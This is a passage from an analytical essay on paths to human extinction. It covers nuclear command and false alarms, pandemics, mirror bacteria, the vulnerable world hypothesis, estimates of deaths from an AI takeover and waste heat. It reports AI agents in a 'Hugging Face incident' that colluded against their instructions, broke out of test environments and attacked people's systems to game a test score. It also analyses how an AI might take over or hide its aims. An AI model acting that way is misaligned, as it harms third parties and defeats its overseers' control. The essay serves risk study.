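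The incident counts against one version of Hanson's doubt. Agents that their developer had tried to isolate found each other within hours, treated one another as partners and worked together against their instructions. But they were the same or similar models, working for the same company on the same kind of task, and most had the same reason to want the scorer's secrets. The incident is much weaker evidence about agents of rival companies with conflicting orders. The agents also were not a coalition against humanity, since they attacked people's property in order to pass a test.

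The evidence about killing is weaker still. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include whether the agents would have done something much more harmful. Nothing they did required them to injure anyone, and we can't infer from a willingness to break into computers for a better score how many would have agreed to kill. The setting was also unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one highly capable research model, used only internally, mainly drove the incident and that the models had reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

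That claim comes from the company whose safeguards failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the company concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The outside investigators had six days on its premises, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their mandate covered only the days around the attack. Their account of the coordination is much stronger than their account of its causes, because they saw more than a thousand unredacted records of what agents did and wrote, though many had small gaps.

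### Electricity, chips and repairs

Machines that could carry out an attack without human help would still have to keep themselves running afterward. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known predictors of extinction from AI, has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts published a reply arguing that even if an AI could do this, killing everyone would be suicide for the AI.

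AI systems run on electricity from a grid whose power stations need human operators. Many parts of that grid can break, and people make and install the replacements. The specialised chips that AI runs on, known as GPUs, last about five to seven years by AI Impacts' estimate. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, a global one with only a few key firms at each step. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has roughly 100,000 parts. Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Engineers learn it on the job from other engineers, and rival organisations have found it hard to copy.

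An AI might be clever enough to work all this out alone, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure without trying, and that if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with perfect hands would help, but dexterity isn't enough, since most people have good hands and still can't make a microchip. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims.

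The AI could also keep the people it needs and force or persuade them to work until machines can take over. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a group of the AI's own choosing, because the necessary experts are particular people in many countries. They would also need food, medicine and spare parts, which other people produce. If machines took decades to replace them, someone would also have to train a new generation. The AI would have to direct a large working population that had strong reasons to sabotage it. If most people were already dead, this would be tight control of nearly everyone left rather than of humanity, and the AI would still have to find some way to kill the last workers.

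An AI that wanted to survive without people could take a simpler way around the problem of secrecy by waiting for companies to develop the machines it needs. Companies already want robots that can repair power lines and run factories, because labour is expensive. They would buy such robots openly, test them for years and help with whatever the robots could not yet do. Practising in the open would not look suspicious, which greatly weakens AI Impacts' warning about detection.

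Present-day automation is still far from replacing human helpers. The Japanese company Fanuc has for more than twenty years run factories in which robots build other robots, reportedly unattended for up to 30 days at a time. After that, people have to bring materials, take away the products and fix whatever has gone wrong. The factories also depend on suppliers and power stations that need people every day. No one is known to have run a power grid or an advanced chip plant for years with machines alone.

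### Two robots and a solar panel

Some writers on AI risk reply that an AI would only have to last until it could build a replacement for modern industry, not keep the existing industry going. In one version of the argument, everyone dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as a brilliant scientist, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it can steer. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots out of scrap. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years or longer, so the AI would have enough time to build the replacement.

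Defenders of this scenario think that today's supply chains are more complex than chipmaking requires, because firms have organised them to keep costs low rather than to keep production simple. An AI that didn't care about cost could build large numbers of much slower and simpler machines that no human company would find profitable.

Sceptics answered that the grid would fail within days, that robots would wear out, and that without trade and transport an AI would need a very long time to rebuild industry. One estimated at least 300 to 3,000 years. When defenders pointed out that the scenario uses solar panels and no grid, the same sceptic conceded that an AI could probably recover, though painfully and slowly. He still thought that most AIs would not start in this position, since the first very capable systems would need large data centres.

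How long salvaged chips last makes an enormous difference. Suppose the robots find 100 million usable chips, and that chips fail at a constant rate:

| Average working life | Left after 30 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | about 670,000 | about 6 | none |
| 30 years | about 37 million | about 3.6 million | about 4,500 |

If chips lasted six years on average, in the middle of AI Impacts' range, the AI would have a few decades to learn how to make new ones. If careful cooling and cleaning could extend this to 30 years, as defenders think possible, it would have centuries. It might have longer than either row implies, because spare chips stored in a dry box would age more slowly than chips in use. But chips are useless without memory, power supplies and other components, which the AI would also have to salvage or replace.

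Whether robots could maintain their numbers without people depends on *R*, the average number of working replacements that each robot builds before it breaks down. Starting with 1,000 robots, an *R* of 1.1 gives about 6,700 after 20 generations, while an *R* of 0.9 leaves about 120, and the number keeps falling towards zero. Sceptics suspect that *R* would be below 1 because each robot built from scrap would be clumsier and less reliable than the one that made it. Nobody has measured *R* for a world without human suppliers.

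Even if *R* were slightly above 1, a line of robots that began with only two might well die out by chance. If the number of replacements each robot made followed a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of this kind) with an average of 1.1, such a line would die out about two-thirds of the time, mostly through early accidents, while a line that began with 1,000 would almost never die out. The defenders' claim is therefore far more convincing for a world that already has many capable robots than for one with a couple of laboratory machines, and the number of robots is growing.

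A commenter on AI Impacts' article complained that it never considers how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious partial solutions. He agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but was more interested in how long. The arguments on both sides suggest that the answer changes as more of industry is automated. An AI that killed everyone today would almost certainly stop running soon afterwards, but if it waited until companies had automated mines, power stations and chip plants, it might continue indefinitely.

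### Whom this dependence would restrain

The upkeep argument assumes an agent that has long-term goals and understands what it needs to survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might lack such goals and that murder-suicide happens among humans. It adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone, because it would gain little from collecting power and resources. This is a fair answer for an AI that kills to secure its own future, but it doesn't cover one that follows the instructions of someone who wants humanity to end. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, preached an apocalypse. A group like it might care little whether its AI outlived everyone.

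An agent might also misjudge its own position. The agents at OpenAI spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and one volunteered for an experiment that apparently ended its run permanently. Others then warned the group not to repeat it. An AI could be equally wrong about how long its chips would last, and might not discover the error until everyone was dead.

Those agents also showed little attachment to continuing. One could get permission for a risky experiment only by accepting "permadeath", and it went ahead. Many volunteers had already given up on passing, and every agent's run was going to end with its task anyway, so this is weak evidence about an AI that expects to last for years. But it shows that an agent can work hard towards a goal while giving its own survival very little weight.

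An agent that foresees its own end and minds it has a real reason to keep people alive while it depends on them. But it would also have reasons to take control of the power stations and chip plants, limit what people could do to it, and hurry to replace them. Its need for human labour could delay extinction by decades without preventing a takeover.

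## Harm that spreads after a single act

An agent that could not keep its machines running for decades, or a person with very few accomplices, might still do enormous damage if the damage continued without them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes two ways a small beginning can turn into a global catastrophe. With *leverage*, the harm grows enormously in one or a few steps, usually because people have built a system that concentrates power, such as a nuclear chain of command. A *cascading* harm grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does when each patient infects a few others. In both cases, whoever starts the harm does not have to carry out most of it.

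### Who can order a nuclear launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may consult military advisers, but they must then pass on the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 policy and finds that it rests largely on tradition. The rule helps prevent a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from starting a war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but reformers now worry more about an unwise order from the president. In France and Britain, the decision also normally belongs to one elected leader.

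A nuclear strike depends on thousands of people besides whoever orders it. They maintain missiles, crew submarines and relay messages through perhaps 250 separate systems, an estimate from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications. But the decision-maker would not have to recruit any of them, because governments have done so openly over decades and have trained them to carry out a valid order within minutes.

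These people believe they are deterring an attack or would be answering one, and none of them has agreed to help destroy humanity. An officer in a missile silo can't check the reasons for an order. American officers may refuse an illegal order, but they would have very little time to decide whether it was illegal. So the argument that helpers would refuse to take part in their own destruction is weak here. To start a nuclear war, an outsider might need to control only one leader's decision, or what that leader believed about an incoming attack.

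### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Satellites and radar would warn leaders of a missile attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. A leader who wanted to respond before the missiles landed would have only minutes to decide.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system.

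On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

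People can easily exaggerate how close these incidents came to war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation too. But both alarms show that false signs of an attack can start military preparations even when nobody wants a war. They ended harmlessly because people checked one source of information against another that did not share its fault. Someone who wanted to deceive a leader would probably have to corrupt several sources at once, or wait for a crisis in which one was enough. This would be difficult but would not require control over most people.

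### What the first mover could not control

A nuclear first strike would trigger retaliation by forces the attacker did not control. Nuclear powers have worked hard to ensure this, because an enemy who could prevent retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that strategists particularly valued missile submarines because an attacker was unlikely to destroy them all. American command systems must keep working during and after an attack. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would have let a few duty officers order a launch after their leaders had died.

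Someone who caused the first launch could therefore start a war involving thousands of warheads, but could not stop it or choose its targets. Retaliating governments would fire at the enemy's forces and cities, and would have little reason to use warheads on neutral countries or remote islands. Most of the world's people would live through the explosions, and whether they survived afterward would depend largely on the climate.

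### Famine after a nuclear war

Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and cool the ground. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported in August 2022 on a study led by Rutgers University climate scientist Lili Xia of how this would affect food supplies. Her team studied six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. For each amount, they used a climate model to estimate changes in light, temperature and rainfall, then used crop and fishery models to estimate the effect on food production.

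Xia's team assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade in food would stop. They then asked how many people each country could keep alive in the second year on 1,911 calories a day if everyone else got nothing.

| Soot | Warheads used on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
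| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows represent wars between India and Pakistan. The last row represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, which would lower the temperature over cropland by up to 15 °C. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year of its food data. Even if nobody is counted in both of the last two columns, about a billion people would be left.

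That number could be too low or too high. Xia's team left out emergency foods and changes in farming, which might save many people. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and extra ultraviolet light. Their count of deaths ends before crop production in the worst case would reach its lowest point, about 90 per cent below normal, in the third or fourth year.

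Critics mostly dispute the amount of soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, examined each step from the explosions to the famine but did no modelling of its own. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Researchers know too little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how fires would spread through rubble and how much soot rain would wash out. The largest scenario the committee suggested has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. The committee thinks a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

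Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports broad agreement that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling. Scientists disagree about whether that much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. University scientists generally expect severe effects, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories doubt them. Ross points out that those laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, which the prospect of a worldwide famine would undermine. This is a good reason to want independent tests, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

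In 1983 a group of biologists wrote in *Science* that they could not exclude human extinction after a large nuclear war. Most analysts now do not predict extinction, even when they accept the worst estimates of soot. In a 2012 interview, Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had helped to model the case of 150 million tonnes of soot, put the chance that nobody would survive it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He expected the Southern Hemisphere to fare better than the Northern. In the model used by Xia's team, Australia could still feed its people in the worst case, mainly because its wheat would survive, though refugees might arrive in large numbers. Vermeer's team at RAND also expected survivors.

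Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe a slower route, in which a nuclear war destroys civilisation, the survivors never rebuild it, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have prevented kills them. It is unclear whether a collapse would last that long, but the first mover's control would have ended long before the outcome was known.

### An infection that needs no orders

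Nuclear retaliation requires people to obey orders, but an infection doesn't. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, a single case leads to this many new cases in the *n*th generation:

new cases = R^n

With *R* = 3, there would be about 59,000 new cases in the tenth generation, 14 million in the fifteenth, and 10.5 billion in the twenty-first, which is more than the world's population. If each generation took five days, the twenty-first would arrive after 15 weeks, without the person who caused the first infection having to do anything else.

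There would not be enough people for the twenty-first generation, of course, and the growth would slow down well before then. One reason is immunity. If only a share *s* of the people whom a patient meets can still catch the disease, each case infects *R* × *s* others. With *R* = 3, the epidemic starts to shrink once fewer than a third of people can catch it. Many more will still be infected as it declines, but not everyone. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share *x* who never catch the disease satisfies:

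x = e^(−R(1 − x))

| *R* | Share never infected | People out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | about 490 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | about 57 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | about 370,000 |

These people escape without hiding or otherwise protecting themselves. But the table may be too optimistic about a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects. People who recover shield others because they don't pass the infection on when they are exposed again. Deaths provide the same protection only if the survivors meet fewer people as the population shrinks. If the survivors gathered in a few crowded places and had as many contacts as before, the disease could keep spreading.

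Frightened people usually cut their contacts with others. With *R* = 3, cutting contacts by more than two-thirds makes an epidemic shrink. If people reduced *R* from 3 to 0.8 right after the tenth generation, about 240,000 more would catch the disease. If they waited another five generations, or 25 days, about 57 million more would catch it after the reduction. A disease that took longer to notice would therefore be harder to stop, because people would not know to stay apart.

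Isolation can also work where nobody has immunity or medicine. In the 1918 pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let passengers from an Auckland ship come ashore and lost more than a fifth of its people. Medicine usually comes later, though in 2020 researchers developed and tested the first vaccines against a new disease in less than a year. A disease that killed people very fast might disrupt the laboratories and factories needed to develop and produce vaccines.

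Someone who releases an infection can't direct it to an island that has closed its harbour, because each new case depends on contact between people.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms that might spread without relying on contact between people. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same forms of the main ones. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so was at least a decade away and would need major advances and a lot of money. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells before they looked into the risks.

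The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise many threats by the shapes of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium. Its natural enemies might also fail to recognise it. The scientists could not rule out that it would settle in many environments and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. This could happen without anyone intending it, if a laboratory created the organism for good reasons and accidentally lost control of it. The scientists recommended that no one make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

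Some critics doubt that a mirror bacterium would thrive outside a laboratory, because much of the food in nature would be in the wrong form for it. The scientists had considered this in a long technical report and thought the bacterium could probably find enough food. A conclusive test would be hard to devise, since the most direct one would require making a mirror bacterium, which the scientists want nobody to do.

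If the scientists are right, this would threaten isolated survivors more seriously than an ordinary epidemic. An island could turn away infected visitors but would find it much harder to keep out bacteria that lived in soil and water and attacked its crops. People in sealed shelters might survive for a time on stored food. Mirror bacteria are therefore a possible exception to RAND's view that a pathogen would not plausibly cause extinction unless someone intended it. However, nobody has observed such an organism, and one that harmed a large share of species would not necessarily kill every human.

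The policy response has mostly been meetings and recommendations. Scientists discussed the risk at Asilomar in California in February 2025, in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. None of these steps legally binds a government or a private laboratory. Deciding what to restrict is difficult because mirror-image molecules that can't reproduce may be useful as medicines, and some chemists fear that broad restrictions would stop harmless work. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life as one of its reasons for setting the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight.

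### Bostrom's conditional claim

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general account of how such dangers might arise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition:

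- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes
- no reliable system exists for solving global problems that require countries to cooperate
- people and governments have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person would struggle to destroy hundreds of cities, but among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy at least one, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, without cooperating or even knowing of one another. In another example, five people with modest skills could make a biological weapon in a year that would kill billions after a single release. Such a weapon could devastate civilisation even if it were much harder to make than the bomb, because only one team would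 need to succeed.

He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is mainly about devastation rather than extinction. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. If 15 per cent of people died today, nearly seven billion would remain. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about extinction and other permanent losses, but it would need separate evidence.

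Hanson objects in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that nobody has produced data over time showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He cites Kelly's claim that an individual's power to kill has not grown. He also quotes Sandberg, who co-wrote *Defence in Depth* and had found no strong trend either. Sandberg reckoned that nuclear weapons and assault rifles offer about the same killing power per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams. A reader replied that a thief does not have to pay for the support team. The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming vulnerable in this way, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's conditional claim, since a single discovery could make small groups more destructive.

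The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, doubts that inventing is like drawing balls blindly from an urn. Inventors build on existing technologies, so he thinks researchers could map the likely branches in advance and find the black balls, the catastrophic technologies, before anyone invents them. The warning about mirror bacteria is a promising example, since it came when making them was thought to be at least a decade away. But publishing such a map could help the people it was meant to stop. In Bostrom's imagined world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, the physicist Leo Szilard faces the same dilemma, because he cannot persuade his colleagues to keep the secret without telling them what it is.

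Bostrom thinks that full protection against some black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, strong enough to stop any small group before it acted. Both critics also worry about this remedy. Hanson wants the dangers of more government examined as carefully as the benefits, and Ćirković argues that oppressive surveillance could produce more of the embittered people it was supposed to catch. If Bostrom is right, something close to tight control of humanity might be necessary to stop a few people from destroying it, even though those people would not need such control to do so.

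### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth* separates three layers of protection. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term survival impossible. For a threat to cause extinction, all three have to fail:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any one of them halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that, with a large enough budget, it is usually best to strengthen all three layers, because the first improvements to each tend to be the cheapest.

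Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan needing many helpers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, that the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of becoming global, and that a global catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The probability of extinction is then one in a million. A self-spreading harm that needed only a few helpers might raise the first figure to 10 per cent and the second to 50 per cent, which would make extinction 50 times as likely, at 1 in 20,000. But even if a global catastrophe were certain, the probability of extinction could not rise above 1 in 1,000 unless such a catastrophe also became more likely to kill everyone.

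*e* might well rise, because an infection that spreads despite every attempt to contain it is probably worse than an average one. Estimating *e* from past epidemics, all of which left plenty of survivors, would therefore be a mistake.

Still, as Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors point out, a contagious disease would have to reach disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples to kill everyone. An agent could search for the people the disease had missed and anticipate where they would hide, but it would have to keep searching after society had collapsed, doing the work that the disease had spared it at first. A change that made the whole planet uninhabitable would not require a search.

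## Extinction as a side effect of changing the environment

People could lose what they need to survive even if nobody wanted them dead. An agent might cover the land with factories, heat the planet or block its sunlight because its projects needed the space or energy, and it could do so without giving anyone orders. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* treats this as a main reason to doubt that remote communities would survive an AI takeover. A bomb has a limited blast radius and immunity slows an epidemic, but a growing industrial civilisation might keep expanding until it ran short of matter and energy.

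### Smallpox and the passenger pigeon

Humans have wiped out some forms of life deliberately, by searching for the last of them, and others by accident. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers looked for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. In India they searched from house to house and offered rewards for reports of new cases. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

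The campaign against smallpox had advantages that a hunt for the last humans would lack. Smallpox infects only people, so searchers did not have to look for it in animals, and its easily recognised rash helped them find cases. Most people also wanted the campaign to succeed.

People drove the passenger pigeon to extinction without planning to. North America probably had 3 to 5 billion of these birds in the early nineteenth century. Hunters learned by telegraph where the flocks were nesting and sent the meat to the cities by rail, while settlers cut down the forests that fed the birds. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio senate reported that the pigeon needed no protection. Hunters shot the last confirmed wild birds around 1900, and the last captive bird, Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

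By the 1890s the birds were too scarce for commercial hunting to pay, yet they continued to decline. Many biologists think the birds could breed successfully only in enormous flocks, which overwhelmed predators by sheer numbers. If so, the last few groups would have died out even if nobody had found them, because they were already too small to replace their losses.

The comparison with humans fails here because small groups of people can recover, as the Pitcairn islanders did. People can also store food, move somewhere cooler, work out what is killing them and fight whoever is responsible. And although the pigeon's extinction was an accident, the hunters meant to kill each bird they shot. Reducing the human population would therefore not be enough. The environment would have to become one in which no group could live, however resourceful.

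If an agent made the environment uninhabitable, it would not need to hunt the survivors, because every refuge depends on air, water, food and a bearable temperature. A sealed shelter could provide these for a while, but its pumps and cooling systems would wear out, and its occupants would have no industry to supply new ones.

### Why indifference might be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI could destroy life on Earth without disliking it. He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and could pursue its goals better with more resources. Living things contain energy, so the AI could burn them as fuel. Soares recalls, though he hadn't checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers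 there in a day.

The Sun and the asteroids offer far more energy and material than living things do. Soares answers that the AI would not have to choose between them, and that it would gain by taking the energy in living things as long as this exceeded the energy needed to collect it. Taking the Sun's energy would also kill people, because Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

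Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. Killing them might be easier than watching them forever. This may be a good reason for an AI to kill people, but the deaths would then be deliberate rather than a side effect. The AI would have to look for survivors, unless its industry killed everyone first.

He then considers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. In his view, cows survive because people can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply once there were cars, and many of the remaining horses survive because people enjoy having them around. Humans would likewise need an AI that cared about them to survive. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which is to give AI systems the aims their developers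 intend.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI could leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth and lose only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. People could not count on trading for the sunlight either, because the AI might have a better use for it than anything they could make with it.

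### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity, but he draws a different conclusion. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He writes that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year". Because these gains are so small, even a very weak preference about people would outweigh them.

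Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend much more than that to preserve the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doubts anyone can be confident that an AI would have no such preferences.

He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, but he thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause than several others. Rival AIs fighting one another might be unable to risk even a short delay. A weak AI might kill people to win or keep power. Or an AI might have some other aim that conflicted with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre.

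Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care about humans is that humans care a little about creatures with no power over them. When he made this case in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another essay by Soares, one reader replied that he hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without any chickens. An AI with that attitude might treat living people kindly and still not care whether any more were born.

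Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that even people who love nature would probably remove its most painful parasites if they could. An AI might similarly preserve a version of humanity that it had altered to suit itself. It might also grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

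Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. Several would be terrible for people but leave many alive. Their reply is therefore a better argument that humanity would lose control of its future than that it would die out.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, has tried to put numbers on these possibilities. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have already seized practically all power. He then expects about half of the people now alive to die on average, and puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25 per cent. He considers three causes:

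| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | a 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| Taking or keeping power | 5%, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | about 25% of people on average, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | an 8% chance of many deaths |

More than half of his probability of extinction comes from industrial expansion, which does not require the AIs to control people or want to harm them. He thinks this expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. But he gives an 85 per cent chance that they would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, either because they cared or because some other power, perhaps an alien one, would reward them for it.

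Greenblatt then allows a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, or caught in an industrial race. They might also never get round to it, since people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities. The passenger pigeon died out, for example, although many Americans would presumably have preferred it to survive. Multiplying the 85 per cent chance that slight motivation exists by the 80 per cent chance that it is enough gives about 70 per cent. He raises the chance of avoiding mass death from expansion to about 75 per cent, because the AIs might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly.

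The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure, which nobody can measure. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. Greenblatt describes his own estimates as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He also counts some drastic changes made to people without their consent as deaths, so his 25 per cent may include cases in which those people are still alive.

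Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that an AI that cared slightly about people might still prefer a galaxy to Earth if it had to give up one for the other. Similarly, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt answers that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up a small share of whatever one has, however much that share would buy. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That seems right about people, but it does not show that a trained AI would care in the same way.

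An AI that spared people might still destroy their environment. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people in a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, so an AI with very little regard for them might boil the oceans and maintain a shelter for the survivors. Humanity would then survive only as long as the AI chose to keep the shelter running.

### How much industry would overheat the planet

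Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, ask how long a civilisation could increase its energy use before this heat made its planet uninhabitable. Human energy use now adds only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have put into the air.

A warmer planet radiates more energy into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction *x* of the sunlight that the planet absorbs, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming can be written as:

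ΔT = T × ((1 + x)^(1/4) − 1)

Here *T* is the temperature before the extra heat, measured in kelvin. The following example is a rough calculation from Balbi and Lingam's figures, not one they work through themselves. Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts (trillion watts) of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts. If machines gave off a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs, or about 12,000 terawatts, the formula gives a warming of 6 to 7 °C. The lower figure uses the temperature at which Earth as a whole radiates into space (255 K), and the higher one uses the average surface temperature (288 K). Energy use would have to grow about 600-fold to reach that level, or just over nine doublings.

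The same calculation, using the surface temperature, gives these times for greater amounts of warming:

| Warming before feedbacks | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Time at 3% growth a year | Time if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 10% | 600 | about 220 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | 18% | 1,100 | about 240 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | 72% | 4,400 | about 280 years | 12 years |

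Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of Earth too hot for humans. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet might begin to lose its water. Real temperatures would probably be higher than the formula gives, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If a watt of waste heat warmed the surface as much as a watt from carbon dioxide does on standard estimates, the 7 °C in the table would become about 18 °C. But climate models are much less reliable so far outside present conditions.

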